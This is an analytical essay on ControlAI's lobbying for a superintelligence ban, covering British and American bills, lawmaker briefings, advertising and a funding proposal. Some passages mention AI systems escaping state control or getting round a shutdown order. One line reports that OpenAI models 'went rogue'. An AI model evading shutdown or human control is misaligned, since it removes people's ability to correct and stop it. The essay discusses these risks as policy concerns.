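ControlAI's main effort in the Commons before the bill was NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. The minister would also have had to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that this could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

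Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored NC12. The Commons does not seem to have adopted it, since by July Sobel was urging the Lords, in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, to take it up in the autumn.

ControlAI also counts public declarations by lawmakers, and had recorded 21 in the UK by April 2026. A declaration counts if the lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after ControlAI has briefed them in person. This is a better test than a signature because the lawmaker has to say something about the issue themselves. There is about one declaration for every six supporters, but the share of supporters who have made one is lower if some made several.

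### The comparison with other campaigns

In an EA Forum post, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety. They looked at how fast each had recruited, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had used fewer resources, and they recommended more funding.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclosed all of this and asked for criticism.

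Their headline comparison counts MPs together with peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The comparison changes if it includes only MPs, who are the hardest to recruit and matter most for passing laws, though the figures allow this for only some campaigns.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | about 47 | 16 | 2.9 |
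| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. It had a harder start than those two, though, as hardly anyone in Parliament had heard of extinction risk from AI when it began. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and polls already showed a majority for a referendum. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over a hundred staff and persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

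The assessment is less convincing on how much each campaign asked of its supporters. It rates ControlAI's request as "high" and gives publicly backing specific legislation, at some risk to one's career, as an example of that level, but the campaign statement backs no specific legislation. The assessment also puts ControlAI's reach at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. That is roughly the size of the two Westminster houses alone, although 32 of the 125 supporters are from elsewhere. If the total includes the devolved legislatures, the share is closer to 7%.

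### The argument over evidence

The critic who counted 35 MPs thought the whole record "pretty underwhelming". Briefing 150 lawmakers proves little, the critic wrote, and the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day. The critic would see it as better evidence if a good number of lawmakers made AI takeover one of their main issues. The critic also thought it an open question whether ControlAI was doing more good than people working for modest gains, such as more money for the government's AI Security Institute or better tests of AI models.

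Alfour replied that this missed his point. Experts had warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, and he said the 112 supporters showed that the experts were wrong. He also thinks that people who fear extinction have a duty to say so, whether or not it is good strategy. The head of CeSIA, a French group that also tries to raise awareness of AI risk, called ControlAI's record impressive.

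Alfour is right that a politician can sign a statement about extinction and superintelligence without being ridiculed, which many people doubted in 2024. But his essay also accused much of the AI safety field of avoiding the subject and presented ControlAI's method as better. Signatures on a mild statement cannot support that broader claim. The critic's test was fair, and at least one MP has since met it.

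### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026, using a procedure that gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Its published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses, though the version that reaches MPs may differ.

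The definition of superintelligence covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, regardless of how intelligent the system is. This avoids the difficulty in *A Narrow Path* that nobody can yet say where superintelligence begins. But the definition is broad. It would include a perfectly obedient system that had the ability, and might include a specialised hacking program that could cripple police communications.

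Most of the practical effect would come from the rules on precursors, the things a developer would need on the way to superintelligence. Large suppliers of compute would have to record who uses it, how much and for what purpose. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering the training data, against improving their models' ability to do four things without meaningful human direction: hack, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money and develop dangerous technology.

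The draft bill treats automated AI research most harshly. Anyone who deliberately set AI to do a substantial part of AI research, using designs or methods that no person had approved before each stage, would commit a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The ban would apply once the Home Secretary had named automated AI research in regulations. The draft requires the Home Secretary to do this but sets no deadline. Google DeepMind, based in London, would then have to organise its research to comply with the ban.

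Developing superintelligence would carry the same maximum sentence whether the developer meant to do it or was reckless about the risk. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that there was a substantial risk and that the developer failed to treat it as a reasonable person would. A court would presume the substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills. New general models are usually better at hacking than earlier ones, so in many trials the court would presume one of the two elements of recklessness from the start. Following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

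Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same ceiling as in Britain's online safety law. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, the maximum would be £10 billion, plus up to about £14 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also order the destruction of the models involved. The Home Secretary could halt a company's work for six months at a time without showing that the company had broken any law.

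ControlAI balanced these powers with protection for whistleblowers and for companies that report their own accidents. The draft still needs tidying. For example, the clause on penalties for ignoring the precautions mistakenly cites the subsection on how often the Home Secretary must review an assessment.

The offences cover only work done at least partly in the UK, so a company could escape them by moving its research abroad. To address this, ControlAI's bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Ministers would have to host or co-host an international meeting on superintelligence every six months and report to Parliament each year on the negotiations. A court could check that the meetings took place, but the bill could not make other countries agree to a ban. Sobel accepts that it may not produce a treaty on its own.

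### The letter and the government's answer

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service.

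The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement, because the letter's signatories asked for one. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. Some of the signatories may have been new supporters, but a large share of the 93 seem to have been willing to go further than the statement.

The government had already refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). ControlAI has had little access to the people who make that decision. lgonza and a co-author found that ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group has briefed the prime minister's office, but nearly all its supporters are backbenchers and peers.

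Without government support, the bill depended on getting time for a second reading, its first full debate, which Sobel had set for Friday 13 November. The Commons has about five hours for such bills on a Friday and takes them in order. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) at one stage placed Sobel's twelfth out of 28. MPs usually reach only the first few, so they almost certainly did not debate it, and a single objection is enough to block any bill they have not reached by the end of the day. The bill was not among the 28 that UK Parliament listed for Friday 4 December. If it makes no progress before the parliamentary session ends, it will lapse and Sobel will have to start again.

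## Expansion abroad, public campaigning and the $50 million proposal

ControlAI has expanded its practice of briefing lawmakers individually to Canada, Germany and the United States. In March 2026, Miotti said it had briefed 279 lawmakers, including those in Britain. By August, the figure on ControlAI's website was more than 400.

### Canada

The best results outside Britain are in Canada, where one person has done most of the work. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher, held his first meeting there in July 2025. Miotti and colleagues credited him with briefing 89 lawmakers by April 2026, and ControlAI's page on Canada put the number at more than 120 in June. In late November Buteau, writing as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, counted over 135, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, including more than 100 MPs and more than 20 senators. In February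 2026 alone he briefed 34, which ControlAI says was more than any other non-profit briefed with its entire Canadian staff.

Buteau had never worked in policy, which is why Miotti and colleagues call Canada the best proof that their method doesn't need exceptional people. But he had spent ten years in AI research and had been a senior safety scientist in the Montreal group of Yoshua Bengio, Canada's best-known AI scientist, experience that few new graduates could offer a senator.

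ControlAI also says its work led to Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Its representatives appeared before two House of Commons committees and two Senate committees. In December 2025, Connor Leahy told the Commons ethics committee that Canada should prevent superintelligence on its soil because it could overpower "even Canada's national security apparatus", according to the transcript. Other witnesses came from the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, and one had worked at OpenAI. The committees would probably have studied AI anyway, but the number of witnesses who share ControlAI's fears suggests that the group had some influence over who spoke.

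The Canadian campaign statement, launched in June 2026, goes much further than the British one. ControlAI wrote that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI, so anyone who signs is endorsing a ban. The group announced more than 30 supporters. Twelve signed as individuals, including the former Liberal ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, several Conservatives and several senators. The only other signatory, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party with a little over 20 seats, so one party's decision seems to account for most of the total.

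Buteau reported over 40 supporters in November, nearly one for every three lawmakers he had briefed. Without the Bloc, the total would be about 20, or one in seven. Both rates are below the one in two that ControlAI reports in Britain, as one would expect when the request is harder to agree to.

### Germany and the United States

ControlAI has had far fewer visible results in Germany, where it also had a single staff member. Miotti reported in a March 2026 update that the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany together had doubled in two months to over 100. Buteau accounted for 89 of these by April, so the German share was probably small. In April, the ControlAI statement for Germany had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag. Its adapted text still contained a sentence asking Canada to negotiate the treaty and an invitation to members of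 the House of Lords. ControlAI did not give a separate figure for Germany in its August total.

In the US, about one staff member met 18 of the 535 voting members of Congress (about 3%) in five months and briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to the April plan. By June, ControlAI claimed on its page about its American work that it had given over 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff". That figure combines politicians with their aides, so it does not show whether ControlAI had met more than 18 members by then.

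ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan. It refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they do not deal with extinction risk, although many Americans who dislike AI for other reasons favour them.

### Two American bills

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N* that the bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Offenders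 could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to that for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The other covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

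The libertarian magazine Reason objected that this definition covers AI already in use. The objection is strong against the second test, because the best models already match people at a wide range of mental work. A court might read "broad range" more strictly, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that. ControlAI's British draft omits this test and applies only to systems that could defeat or get round the state.

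There is no clear evidence that ControlAI was involved in the American bill. ControlAI says it has written draft bills for the UK and the US, but this may refer to the one it produced for each country during its deepfake campaign. The American bill's test about overthrowing the government resembles the British draft, though many people who fear an AI takeover would write something similar. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the two countries' bills together on the day Alex Sobel introduced his in the Commons, but this shows only that they arrived at the same time.

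Sanders had also heard the argument from others. He had already made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, another non-profit, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The bill could make it harder for ControlAI to brief Republicans if they come to see a ban as a left-wing cause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as the work of leading progressives.

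ControlAI also supports another bill, the Kill Switch Act, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, one of its sponsors. The article lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups as supporters too. A bipartisan group in the House introduced the bill after OpenAI models went rogue. It would let regulators slow a dangerous model down, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the threat. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the evidence, including the model's weights.

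The Act resembles the emergency amendment that ControlAI helped to draft in Britain. It would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a shutdown order works only if officials notice the danger before the AI finds a way round them. So ControlAI is willing to back partial measures that concern loss of control, even though it has warned about governments settling for less than a ban.

### Reaching the public

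ControlAI believes governments will not accept the burden of a ban unless both voters and lawmakers know about extinction risk. Its website has a tool that helps people write to their representatives. By April 2026, more than 30,000 people had used it to send over 200,000 messages, most of them in the US. That is an average of about seven messages per person, so the number of people is the better measure of support.

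The group also had 180,000 email subscribers. About 2% of them, or some 3,600 people, contact a lawmaker when asked. About 2,000 supporters had agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks, and "dozens" had come to trial events in person. By June ControlAI was inviting Americans and Canadians to join local volunteer groups called Citizens Chapters. These numbers are modest for a group that wants to build a mass movement, though it had hardly begun to organise one.

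Advertising and unpaid posts together had received about 200 million views. Each showing of an advert or post counts as a view, so one person can account for many. ControlAI had also worked on 14 projects, some paid and some unpaid, with online creators including the science presenter Hank Green and the animation channel Rational Animations.

Videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Green's programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

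The newspaper was sceptical of such videos, including one titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". It wrote that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The article cites no survey for this, and several of the field's most eminent scientists disagree, but viewers of a sponsored video may never learn that experts are divided. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, complained that money pouring into the opposing camps had polarised the field and distracted policymakers from AI's effects on civil rights.

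Miotti answered that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people, himself included, now get much of their information from creators. That explains why ControlAI pays creators, but it does not address the worry that a sponsor is buying an audience's trust in someone else. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other view seriously and wanted his audience to hear a range of opinions. ControlAI had therefore paid to put its warning on the channel of a presenter who doubted it. Green was open about his doubts and had also interviewed people on both sides without payment.

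### What the money would buy

In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues set out what they would do with far more money. They put the chance of an international ban at about 10% if ControlAI had $50 million a year, and about 30% if it had $500 million. The $50 million figure is rough and could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

The $50 million would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress and six to work on state legislatures. ControlAI would more than triple its British effort and build teams the size of its existing British one for the EU institutions and every other G7 country. For another $5 million, it could put at least one person in many other countries, including nearly all of the G20. The rest would fund policy research, local groups, advertising, and outreach to journalists, religious leaders and other people the public trusts.

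The plan says the American team would have time to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. One ControlAI staff member recently met 18 members in five months, or 3.6 a month. At that rate, eighteen staff would meet about 65 a month and need more than eight months to reach all 535, even if the last members were as willing as the first. Miotti expects later recruits to do at least as well as the first because they inherit a better briefing and a list of politicians who have already signed. That is plausible, but the plan also says the team may end up talking mostly to congressional staff.

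About $16 million would buy advertising. The authors assume a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand views, within a range of $3 to $23. At that price, the money would buy about 1.8 billion views, equivalent to nearly seven for each of the roughly 265 million adults in the US.

| Price per thousand views | Total views | Views per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 20 |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 7 |
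| $23 | 0.7 billion | 3 |

Miotti and colleagues think people must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. At the typical price, the budget would buy only just enough views for one message, and ControlAI has several, so they would aim at a smaller group. A cautious estimate of 800 million views would be enough to reach a tenth of American adults 30 times each.

They hope this would bring in two million supporters within a year. If 2% of them still acted on each email, 40,000 people would write to Congress, an average of fewer than 100 in each of the 435 House districts. ControlAI would concentrate on a few states, perhaps those that decide presidential elections, where campaign staff might notice.

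With $500 million to $1 billion, the group could reach every American at least a dozen times. It would also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and fund other organisations that speak openly about superintelligence.

### Why the authors think so little could be enough

American campaigns on divisive questions cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other. Miotti and colleagues argue that extinction is different, since almost nobody wants to die and the danger is the same for rich and poor, left and right. They say other major campaigns cost at least ten times as much as the $50 million they propose, but their own examples cost about four to eight times as much: about $400 million for abortion in 2024, $185 million for marijuana and $220 million for a Californian vote on gig workers' rights.

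A deeper problem with the comparison is that people who oppose a ban rarely say they would accept extinction. They say the risk is small, or that stopping would let a rival win, and money can spread those arguments as easily as any others. Miotti expects AI companies to fight hard whether or not ControlAI grows. He cites nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund with more than $125 million to spend against candidates who favour regulation. One of his colleagues told a reader that companies would mostly try to create doubt, and were already doing so. That forecast is reasonable, but doubt has delayed action on other dangers for decades.

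### Six barriers

The authors say that their odds come "mostly by gut feeling", after considering six barriers:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as the number of views per dollar, turn out to be right.
3. The approach works at $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the US and in two or three other major countries.
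5. The governments championing a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively, without confusion or distraction.
6. The US, China and other major powers join the ban and try to enforce it globally, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

A 10% chance of passing all six barriers requires an average chance of about 68% at each one, given success at the ones before it (0.68^6 ≈ 0.1). The 30% estimate requires about 82%.

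Those averages are high for the later barriers. If ControlAI has a 90% chance at each of the first three, which concern its own work and funding, it would need about 52% at each of the other three. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Even an issue that reaches the top ten can stay there for years without producing a treaty that binds the US and China. If ControlAI had a 10% chance at the last barrier and 90% at each of the other five, its total chance would be about 6%. At 50% for every barrier, it would be 1.6%.

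Readers on LessWrong criticized the estimate as soon as it appeared. The post's original title cited a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. One reader called this clickbait because the text didn't explain why the larger budget would give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another wanted a record of accurate forecasts, even if only of the group's own costs and results. Others replied that people on the forum routinely state hunches as percentages.

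One author explained that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers, though two leaders of the same campaign are likely to share the same optimism. He had begun to multiply the chances of passing each barrier, then stopped because anyone can lower the result by adding more steps. The method does have this weakness, but leaving steps out raises the result just as easily. The authors changed the title, and the reader who had complained withdrew his downvote.

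### Could the campaign backfire?

One reader thought the plan might make things worse. The reader argued that warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learned AI could be a superweapon would race to build it. In the reader's view, only a movement of ordinary people ready to overrule people in power could prevent this.

A ControlAI author answered that Sam Altman was an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei a researcher, so each did what people in his profession do. The author argued that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution once those people understand that superintelligence would escape their control too. Miotti added that ControlAI aims to inform the public as well as politicians. A co-author argued that no ban is possible without widespread awareness, so anyone who wants a ban cannot avoid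 the risk.

The last argument shows that awareness is necessary, but not that it will do more good than harm. Another reader had discussed AI with two state politicians and found one sensible and the other worried about America winning the race. But governments already knew well by 2026 that AI had military uses, so ControlAI's briefings probably add little to the temptation to race. They may increase the fear of losing control, which other lobbyists have less reason to mention.

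Another reader wanted at least 90% of the growth to happen in the US and thought a ban would be "US-led or bust". The reader wrote that Congress mostly derides European AI law and that American voters ignore other countries except in wartime. ControlAI replied that 60% of the advertising money and the largest group of new policy staff would go to the US. It still wants to try many countries, because two or three determined middle powers could begin negotiations that the US later took over. The reader considered that a Plan C. Since no ban can work if the US keeps building, the reader seems right about where success matters most, but ControlAI's limited track record in the US makes it hard to know whether the extra money would achieve as much there.

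Someone else asked what would happen if the coalition behind a ban included people hostile to technology in general, who went on to ban other things. Miotti agreed that this would be bad, though better than extinction, and said it was one reason ControlAI talks only about superintelligence. He added that it would be "completely fine" for the group to close after winning. ControlAI cannot choose who else supports a ban, even if careful messaging can limit whom it recruits. The coalition forming in the US already includes Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, who agree on little besides their distrust of AI companies.

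Several readers wanted donors to fund the plan anyway. One called ControlAI's strategy "probably now the best investment out there" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, and thought any backfire would be limited. Another put the chance of catastrophe at only 1–5%, multiplied it by annual world output of $111 trillion, and got an expected loss of $1.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. The same reader estimated that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on preventing such disasters.

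Someone can reject ControlAI's odds and still want to give, based on this kind of calculation. If $50 million buys only a 0.1% chance of a ban, a hundredth of the official estimate, and the ban would remove a 1% risk, the expected benefit is 0.1% of $1.1 trillion. That is $1.1 billion, or 22 times the cost. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the ban itself. If slower AI progress cost the world more than $1.1 trillion, a successful campaign would do more harm than good on these figures. The figures also value human survival at a single year's output, which is surely far too low, and a donor who puts the risk at 10% would accept a ban that cost ten times as much.
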